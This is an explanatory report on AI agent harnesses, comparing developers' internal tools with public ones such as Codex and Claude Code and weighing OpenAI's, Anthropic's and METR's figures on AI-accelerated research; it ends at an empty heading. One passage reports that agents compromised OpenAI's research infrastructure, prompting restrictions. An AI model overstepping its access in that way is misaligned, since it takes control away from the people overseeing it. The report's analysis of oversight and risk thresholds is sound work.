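# Internal agent harnesses and public scaffolds for automated AI research

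## What is an agent harness, and what is being compared?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. On its own, a language model can only produce text, so it writes a request to use a tool, such as a shell command. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. This software is called a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. It also supplies the model with prompts, tools and context, returns errors, and determines when to retry or stop.

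The companies that train the leading models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use agents in their own research and report large gains from them. Researchers elsewhere use agents too, but through public harnesses, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which are commercial products, or open-source projects. A developer's staff may also have an internal harness, meaning one, or a version of one, that nobody outside the company can run. Whether internal harnesses explain the developers' gains depends on how much of an agent's work the harness does, which a small job illustrates fairly well.

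### One turn of the agent loop

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to fix a training script that crashes soon after it starts. In Codex, as Bolin explained in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the harness first assembles a prompt, which is the only text the model works from. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, the current directory, any standing instructions the researcher has saved, and finally the request.

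The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call. For the broken script, it will probably call a tool to run the script. The harness runs it, adds the output (for example, a long error trace ending in a message about mismatched array sizes) to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Codex sends the full history every time, so the prompt grows with each step. Since each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the last one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation. The total computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square.

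The model can use the error trace to work out where to look. It sends requests to search for the relevant file, read it, edit it and run the script again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives nearly the same sequence for failing software tests. The harness applies each edit, sometimes after asking the user's permission, and reports the result.

The second run of a training script is harder to handle, because a script that works may run for hours. A harness with a time limit on commands will stop the run and report the timeout to the model, which can then restart the job in the background and check its log. A harness without a time limit keeps waiting for the command to finish. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses and found 34 runs under one of them, PI, that were blocked on a final command that never returned, so the model got no error to act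 on. The paper also examined 192 failures and the agents' responses to them, and found that the model had started the response in 180 cases. The model therefore does most of the repair work, and the harness matters because it determines whether the model receives information about a failure that it can use.

Training logs are long, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Once the conversation passes a threshold, harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code replace the older material with a shorter version, which loses some detail. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear, so a researcher who began with "leave the learning rate alone" might find that the agent has changed it. The harness can also keep the log out of the main conversation by starting a subagent, a separate agent that does part of the main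 agent's task. In Claude Code, the subagent reads the log in its own context window and sends back only a summary.

The turn ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, such as a note that the script now runs, but the harness may end it sooner. OpenHands, an open-source harness, stops a run after repeated identical failing actions, and this rule ended 55 runs in the tests by Li and colleagues. In one of them, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had completed its design but sent the same malformed edit four times, so OpenHands stopped the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed under two other harnesses.

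### Where the harness begins and ends

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and divide the harness into six jobs, which are observation, context, control, action, state, and verification together with governance. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use eight components, mainly to separate the sandbox (what the agent's code can reach) from permissions (what the agent may do without asking). The distinction matters because an agent can delete the wrong files even when its sandbox works correctly. For comparing harnesses, the number of components matters less than what counts as part of the harness. Gertler and colleagues explicitly exclude the model's weights and training data, as well as the environment the agent works on, such as the code it is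 changing. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurry, since developers train some models with a particular harness in mind.

The term "agent harness" can be confused with older uses of "harness". In software engineering, a test harness is the code that runs tests on a program, and AI researchers call the software that runs and scores a benchmark an evaluation harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) aims to distinguish the agent harness from both, and quotes Anthropic's short explanation that Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

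### Kinds of harness

The simplest harness is a bare loop. *ReAct* (2022) introduced the pattern as a prompting method in which the model alternates between written reasoning, which changes nothing outside the model, and actions, which return an observation. *mini-swe-agent*, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the coding benchmark SWE-bench, is a current descendant. Its agent is about 100 lines of Python, its only tool is the bash shell, and each step simply adds to the message history. The team argues that the special tools and interfaces that helped models in 2024 have become largely unnecessary as models improved. One SWE-bench leaderboard runs every model in this same loop so that differences in score come from the models.

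OpenHands is an open platform that works with models from many developers and lets users configure much of what a bare loop leaves out. Both OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent are generic harnesses. Codex and Claude Code are native harnesses, which their developers make for their own models, and Codex includes separate instruction files for particular GPT models. A native harness can still be open. OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex command-line program, and users can connect it to any server that follows the same interface.

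A researcher who wants a more specialised harness can start from a kit such as Anthropic's Agent SDK. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the SDK runs the same loop as Claude Code and lets the programmer control tools, permissions and cost limits. An outsider can therefore build a private research harness on the same loop as a commercial one.

Internal harnesses are the hardest to describe from outside. In OpenAI's account of security tests in July 2026, which Gertler and colleagues discuss, the company ran its models without the safeguards of its deployed products and later compared a research-evaluation set-up with a production harness and system prompt. OpenAI therefore runs its models under more than one configuration, and the public sees only some of them. Some internal harnesses may be little more than an upcoming version of the public product. *Don't Blame the Large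 Language Model* (2026) points out that harness code changes much faster than developers retrain models, and that an update can alter the tools, the context or the stopping rule while the model stays the same.

### Five things that differ at once

An agent's output depends on at least the model, the harness, the token budget, the working environment and the people steering it. A developer may have an advantage in each.

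An AI company's staff may have a newer model than its customers do. They may also have a larger budget of tokens, the short pieces of text in which models process language. This budget limits how much the model may read and write on a task, and it sets most of the cost. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day by mid-August, which many academic groups would struggle to match. The working environment, meaning the computing cluster, code and data that the agent can reach, may also differ. OpenAI notes that its experiments per researcher rose along with the use of Codex, but also that its available computing power grew considerably over the same period. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and a researcher who knows the codebase presumably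 intervenes more effectively than a newcomer.

An OpenAI project shows how easily credit can go to the wrong factor. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team built a software product entirely with code written by Codex, a public harness. The team estimated that this took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. According to Gertler and colleagues, progress was slow at first because the agent lacked the tools and internal structure it needed to pursue its high-level goals. The team put much of its effort into the environment Codex worked in, which an outsider would not get by installing Codex.

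The factors also change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model was asked to build the same game under two harnesses. As a single agent, it took 20 minutes, cost $9 and produced a broken game. With several agents in a fuller harness, it took six hours, cost $200 and produced a working one. The fuller harness may be better, but its run also cost about 22 times as much, and nobody can tell from these two runs what the single agent would have done with $200.

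Elicitation also complicates the comparison. It is the effort people spend getting the best performance out of a fixed model, through prompts, tools, budget and tuning. A developer's engineers have months of practice with their own model, so a harness they have tuned could beat a public one even if the two have much the same design.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of an internal harness against a public one would change only the harness. Both harnesses would run the same version of the same model on the same tasks, in the same environment, with the same token budget and the same amount of human help. The testers would spend equal effort tuning each harness and record its version. They would need to repeat the test with more than one model, because a harness that suits one model may not suit another. Outsiders cannot run this test because the internal harness is private.

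Li and colleagues come reasonably close for public harnesses. They paired four configurable harnesses with five models on three benchmarks, which makes 60 combinations, and added Codex with GPT and Claude Code with Claude. Every harness got the same tasks and the benchmarks' own time limits, with no custom prompts or extra memory. Each model ran on its own developer's servers. The budget is less well controlled, because all the harnesses requested "high" reasoning effort but that setting may not produce the same amount of thinking in each.

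Using default settings kept the testers from favouring a harness, but it also meant that nobody tried to optimise any pairing. Defaults can also be arbitrary. OpenHands would have capped the model's output at 16,000 tokens in their set-up, so the testers raised the limit to 128,000. Otherwise, the cap might have affected OpenHands' score. Researchers can learn from such a comparison how a harness is likely to perform with its default settings, but less about how well it could perform if an expert team tuned it.

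### Four outcomes

A test also needs an outcome to measure. People who write about research agents use four, and a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in another.

A *benchmark score* is the agent's result on a fixed set of tasks with a predefined way of checking the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, it is the percentage of 500 real software issues that the agent resolves. Scores are repeatable, so they are the natural measure for comparing harnesses, but somebody chose and packaged the tasks in advance.

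*Task success* is the share of real requests that agents complete. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 46% for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This measure is closer to actual work but harder to interpret. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The mix of requests also changes. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate can stay flat even though the agents are getting better.

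*Speed of work* is how much faster people get things done, and even this splits up. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, works through the case of an engineer who spends eight hours a day on two kinds of task, writing documents and writing code changes, at an hour apiece. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still gives four hours to each, and so produces four documents and eight code changes where there used to be four of both. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies somewhere between:

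$$\text{gain on old tasks} \leq \text{gain in value} \leq \text{gain on new tasks}$$

One of METR's illustrations defines value as the square root of the product of documents and code changes, which rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%. When AI makes code changes five times faster, cutting each from five hours to one, the three figures are further apart, at 67%, 124% and 200%. The ordering assumes that people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly, and METR says it could even reverse in practice.

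Developers' reports tend to describe the new tasks. Lopopolo's tenfold estimate does, since the team planned from the start to write no code by hand. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. Counts of code can also overstate the value of what AI produces. In a later note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) observes that AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same function, and that some of it may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

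*Research progress* is the outcome that matters most for the pace of AI, but it is also the furthest from what harness comparisons measure. Faster coding leaves other bottlenecks in place, such as computing power, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its own activity figures. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall progress through higher productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate, arguing that a 40-fold gain should much more than double progress if it means that people's work goes 40 times faster.

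## What do AI developers report from their internal research agents?

OpenAI published measurements of its research agents in September and November 2026, and Anthropic published its own in September. METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, studying how fast the company's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from AI. The figures all suggest that agents are doing far more research work than at the start of the year, but the units differ, and most of the figures depend heavily on what the company chose to count.

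### Running time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI adds up the hours its agents run and divides by eight to get agent-workdays, a measure of activity rather than output. Before June 2026, the agents' total across the research organisation was lower than the human total. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day for October, which is about 46 hours, or nearly two agents running day and night for each person.

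Researchers reach totals like these by running agents in parallel. In October, more than two thirds of them had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. OpenAI's September figures on parallel use include subagents, so a peak of four could mean one agent that the researcher started and three subagents that it started. More hours also don't necessarily mean more research, since an agent that monitors a training run overnight could log far more time than one that fixes a difficult bug in twenty minutes.

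Spending also rose quickly. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The 90th percentile was already above $7,000 in August, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users later reached $23,000. OpenAI bases these figures on the list prices that outside customers pay, so they are not its actual costs, and switching to a more expensive model would raise them even if the agents wrote no more text. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

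OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens.

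OpenAI has modest, indirect evidence that its agents' technical help is useful. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This evidence comes from what researchers did, not from anyone's estimate of an agent's performance.

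The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026, in a series that began in January 2025, but this measure is harder to interpret because the company's computing power was also growing. The experiments also serve different purposes. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, the company added restrictions and had to test them. From July 20 to August 6, these tests used most of the computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) experiments on Astra, its newest class of model. When further restrictions cut Astra's allocation by 59.2% in a week, work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that researchers use whatever computing power is available, even without better agents.

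### How OpenAI counts a success

Success rates measure useful work more closely, but they depend on a judgment of which tasks succeeded. For its September report, OpenAI had its AI classifier, itself an agent, make that judgment. OpenAI grouped tasks by difficulty, based on how long a person would probably need for each, and kept only tasks with a "ground truth" outcome, meaning evidence of whether the work had succeeded. It also left out any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

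These rules make the estimates steadier, but they also favour work that is easy to check, such as repairing a script that then either runs or crashes. If a researcher asks whether an odd result deserves another month of experiments, the classifier may find no clear outcome, and the session drops out of the estimate. The published rate could therefore be too high or too low for research as a whole, depending on how agents do on the vaguer tasks.

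The September report found that success generally rose between January and July across several difficulty groups. Its successes included tasks where a person stepped in, which happened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures, reported by The Rundown AI, cover only tasks that agents completed without human help. That success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The two sets of results measure different things, so they can't be combined into one trend.

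A change in the kinds of task that researchers hand over could produce part of this rise. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of inference coding, which is writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers delegated only these two kinds of task. If checks on training runs made up a fifth of the total, the overall success rate would be

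$$0.2 \times 79\% + 0.8 \times 25\% \approx 36\%.$$

If they grew to three fifths, it would be

$$0.6 \times 79\% + 0.4 \times 25\% \approx 57\%.$$

The overall rate would rise by about 22 points, almost as much as the reported rise on two-to-four-hour tasks, even though the agents had not improved at either job. Grouping tasks by length only partly reduces this effect, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job still fall into the same group. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed and that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the gain. According to the September report, monitoring was a growing use of agents, which would raise the rate. The report also described researchers delegating longer and more high-level work, which would lower the rate within a group if those tasks are harder than others of the same length.

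Researchers' habits could also affect the unaided rate. A researcher supervising one agent may interrupt as soon as it takes a strange route, so the task no longer counts as unaided, while a researcher supervising six may leave the same agent alone long enough for it to recover. These effects probably don't explain the whole improvement, since success also rose on the longer tasks, but they mean that the 46% rate could change even if OpenAI's agents did not.

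### What OpenAI's researchers think of the agents

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months with frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. Taken literally, a team of ten would give up four people, and the remaining six would each need to be about 1.7 times as productive with agents as without them to do the work of ten.

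This calculation is rough because the survey question was hypothetical and a team's output rarely falls in exact proportion to its size. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR had concerns about the survey's sample size and framing, and its own earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. The OpenAI question also asked about the agents as a whole, so the answers don't show whether a respondent who would give up four colleagues for them valued the model, the token budget or the harness.

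The interviews were more mixed. Researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". The interviewers sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited these to people. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

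### Anthropic's index of work led by Claude

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much of a company's research and development its own model carries out, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

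Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude leads this task even though the engineer makes the final decision. Claude would not be leading if a researcher gave it a detailed plan and corrected it at every step, even if this saved the researcher a lot of time.

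The index weights tasks by human working time. In simplified form,

$$\text{share led by Claude} = \frac{\text{human working time assigned to tasks Claude leads}}{\text{human working time assigned to all tasks}}.$$

If Claude leads one eight-hour task and people lead eight one-hour tasks, Claude's share is 50%, even though it led only one task in nine. Weighting tasks by length keeps trivial jobs from dominating the index, but it makes the result depend on good estimates of how long each task takes. Claude also provides some of the ratings, so it might overrate its own role, and a new version might apply the definition differently from an old one.

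Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents do more. OpenAI measures how many of the tasks that researchers give to agents succeed, while Anthropic measures how much of its overall research and development Claude leads. An agent could finish nearly everything people gave it and still score low on Anthropic's index because people kept most of the work for themselves.

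Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* gives a cruder figure: the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Anthropic dates the first upturn to 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of suggesting code for an engineer to copy and paste. Running code required a harness, so the timing suggests that having an agent loop matters a great deal, although the models were improving at the same time. This evidence doesn't help much in choosing between two harnesses that both have an agent loop.

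### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study is the most thorough outside look at whether this activity speeds up model improvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

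The main result comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Models that took different sets of tests can therefore get comparable scores, provided that enough of the tests overlap. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal data to the public data, so AECI values are not directly comparable with values on Epoch's public index.

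To detect acceleration, the analyst plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines, one on each side of a chosen date. METR's estimate is the ratio of their slopes:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}.$$

METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast in the last year as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only part of the uncertainty, since other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, and that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. A model can improve quickly at problems with a clear answer without improving as much at choosing which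 experiment to run.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that with only the public models, one could still make a case for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

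Progress has sped up by a similar amount before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Agents presumably had little to do with that acceleration. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent speed-up is measured against a rate that was already high, which makes it more impressive. But a new training method can evidently nearly double the rate of progress, so a speed-up of that size is, on its own, weak evidence that AI is doing the research.

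### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the contributions are additive, a ratio of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Globaia, an organisation that summarised the findings, reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, and that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

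Anthropic gave a very different explanation for one of the jumps in capability, the one seen in its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. This can fit with METR's estimate for October, because later models might have contributed much more. But it shows how hard it is to assign credit from a benchmark trend alone.

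Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning about AI's share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it did not settle the matter even for those who saw it. METR's staff had access to unpublished benchmark scores, training data and analyses of AI speed-ups, so their judgement still deserves some weight.

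METR's review of an earlier Anthropic document shows that the public version of a report can omit useful information from the private one. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

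Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold as met when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, and concludes that those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

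### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the researchers' speed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, explains the difference with a simple calculation. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", which are improvements in algorithms and architecture that get more out of the same hardware. Researchers can only speed up the multipliers. If compute and multipliers each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, doubling the total to four units while compute grows as before requires three units from the multipliers, three times their earlier contribution. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

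Finding multipliers also takes experiments, which need computing power as well as people. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the rate of discovery follows the square root of their product:

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experimental compute}}.$$

Without extra compute, doubling the rate at which researchers discover multipliers takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI is now multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

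The agreement between these two numbers is limited evidence that they are right, because Cotra's figure depends on the assumed formula and the staff's figure is the kind of self-report that METR has found hard to calibrate. In a July note, METR guessed that progress would double when researchers were only about 3.5 times as productive. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier estimate from 2026, put the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering and only 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall progress. Researchers speed up more than research does in all of these estimates, but the size of the gap varies widely. A harness that doubled the speed of coding could therefore have quite a small effect on the pace of new models.

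### Do these figures show that internal harnesses are better?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic get much more from agents than other people do, the published figures don't show that better harnesses are the reason, because none of them compares the same model in an internal and a public harness. Between March and October, OpenAI's researchers got newer models, spent more on tokens and changed what they delegated. Their harness probably changed too, but the figures don't show how much each change contributed to the rise from 23% to 46%. The gap between checking training runs and writing inference code was 54 points, more than twice that rise, so the choice of task alone can easily hide a moderate harness effect.

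OpenAI's disclosures about its tools weaken the inference further. The only harness named in its September report is Codex, which outsiders can also use and which researchers credited with helping on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's staff may have a different version, and the company notes that its measurements miss some use because its tools and systems are changing so quickly. Staff also connect Codex to more of their own systems than outside firms do. *Enterprise signals*, published by OpenAI, finds that 95% of active users at OpenAI rely on plugins in a given week, compared with 21% at the leading outside firms. Plugins can supply reusable instructions and links to company data, so some of OpenAI's advantage may come from how its staff have set up a public product.

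Anthropic's index attributes the work to its model, Claude, and the informal reports of a 12-fold gain attribute it to "internal models". METR's benchmark ratio is even less direct evidence about the harness that researchers use, because it measures the models that the research produces. A better research harness could raise the ratio indirectly by helping people find improvements sooner. The ratio could also rise without any speedup in research, if a better harness for running the benchmarks got higher scores from the same model.

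The evidence for advantages other than a better internal harness is more direct. Anthropic has models that the public cannot use, and including them changes METR's estimate. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that AI companies can also do much more than outsiders with the same models, because they have vastly more computing power. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, likewise reads the September figures as a sign of what early access to models and large budgets can do. The companies may well have better internal harnesses too, but the results can be explained without assuming so.

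OpenAI could probably narrow the question without a new experiment. Its classifier already groups sessions by difficulty and judges whether they succeeded. If its records also include the model and harness version, OpenAI could compare the same model's success rates before and after a harness update, on the same kinds of task and with similar token budgets.

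## How do developers' internal harnesses differ from the products they sell?

Outsiders know more about the leading harnesses than about most commercial software. OpenAI publishes Codex's code. Anthropic keeps Claude Code's code private but accidentally released it in March 2026. At each company, staff and customers appear to use versions of the same harness. The versions differ mostly in what the company connects to them and which features staff get first.

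### Codex and what OpenAI adds to it

Codex accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens that people at OpenAI generate in a week, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Heavy users dominate that figure, and the average employee's share is a little over 85%. In the research department, median use rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI seems to be comparing Codex mainly with ChatGPT, so these shares may leave out agents that researchers run through separate research code.

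OpenAI lists four parts of Codex as open source: the command-line program, the software development kit, a collection of skills (reusable instructions) and the base environment for cloud runs. The code editor extension and the web version are closed, but *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) explains that they run on the same agent loop as the command-line program. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi) describes this shared harness as open source, so anyone can read the loop that the closed versions use.

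OpenAI's engineers also do much of their work on Codex in public. Epoch AI counted 7,524 sets of changes accepted into Codex's public repository between April 2025 and June 2026. They came from 497 accounts, 41 of which Epoch AI identified as core collaborators. But outsiders can't tell from the repository which settings, private additions or models OpenAI's staff use with the code.

Staff certainly have access to unreleased models. The median researcher's spending on agents rose steeply in late July, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that this was when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. According to an OpenAI engineer cited by Willison, OpenAI trains its Codex models for the Codex harness, so a new model may already suit the public harness when staff start using it.

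Staff can also connect Codex to systems that no customer can reach. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an internal agent that answers questions about the company's more than 600 petabytes of data across 70,000 datasets. Employees, including researchers, can call it from the Codex command line. It draws on past database queries, experts' descriptions of the data, the code that produces each table, internal documents and Slack messages. It also saves corrections so that it can reuse them.

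In one of OpenAI's examples, an employee asks how many people used ChatGPT's image generator each day over the previous month. Without its memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, it had a record of which tables to use and finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds. This is a single example that OpenAI chose, and the question isn't a research task, but it shows how much an agent can gain from stored information about a company's data. OpenAI built the agent with tools that it also sells, so another firm could build one for its own data.

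Teams also write instructions and checks for their own code. The OpenAI team that built a product entirely with Codex first tried one large instruction file, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date. Lopopolo explains that the team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points the agent to more detailed documents. Engineers also had Codex write custom linters (programs that check code against a set of rules) whose error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. Each change got its own running copy of the product, with logs that the agent could search. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment.

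### How the Claude Code source leaked

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Developers usually compress a program before publishing it, which removes comments and shortens names. They can also create a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included its source map by mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains that Anthropic's build tool, Bun, creates these files unless a developer turns them off. The map pointed to a publicly downloadable archive of the complete source on Anthropic's cloud storage.

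Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the discovery on X on March 31, and within hours other people had copied the code to GitHub. It had about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. One copy received 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks (users' own copies), according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic withdrew the release and sent GitHub takedown notices, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Some developers received notices for copies of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which did not contain the leaked source. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said those notices were unintentional and that the leak happened because the team made a mistake in a manual step of its release process.

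Anthropic confirmed the leak but said little about the code. The company said that a release had contained "some internal source code", blamed human error in packaging, and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). The leak exposed the harness but not the model's weights. Nolan also reports that an early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* cites an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the code contained dozens of flags for features that appeared complete but had not shipped.

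Most of what readers found was about the product customers already had. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises their findings. The harness has more than 40 tools, each with its own permission check. Its memory consists of a short index always in the model's context, note files the model opens when needed, and old transcripts it can search. The harness shortens long conversations in stages, starting with old tool outputs. After compressing a whole conversation, it restores up to 5,000 tokens from each of the files the agent used most recently.

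Anyone could already read the code for the features above, in compressed form, in the npm package. Some commenters thought the leak mattered little because that package was public, but the leak also included code that Anthropic removes before it publishes Claude Code.

### How one codebase produces two versions

yitianlian, in *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight*, gives the most detailed account of how this works. Anthropic's programmers mark staff features with a check on the type of user, which is "ant" for employees. When the company builds the public version, it sets the user type to "external". The build tool can then tell that every check for "ant" will fail, so it deletes the code behind the check, along with any files that only this code needs. Programmers call this a build-time flag. Customers can't turn the feature on, because the code never reaches their computers.

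Code controlled by a runtime flag is still included in the public version. Claude Code checks an Anthropic server for which features to turn on for the account, then stores the result. Identical copies can therefore behave differently for two customers, and Anthropic can change that behaviour without an update. Staff can override these flags on their own machines, but the same setting has no effect for customers because the override also requires a staff login. This makes harnesses harder to compare, since two runs of the same version of Claude Code may have used different features.

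yitianlian counted at least 291 checks for staff across 143 files, 89 other build-time flags and more than 500 runtime flags. *Inside Claude Code* also reports features whose flags compile to "false" in the public version, so the existence of build-time flags doesn't depend on one reader. The counts do. yitianlian estimates that customers can't see 30% to 40% of the functionality, without explaining how, and this figure deserves little weight. One check might guard a large subsystem and another a single line of debugging output.

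### Staff features that could affect the work

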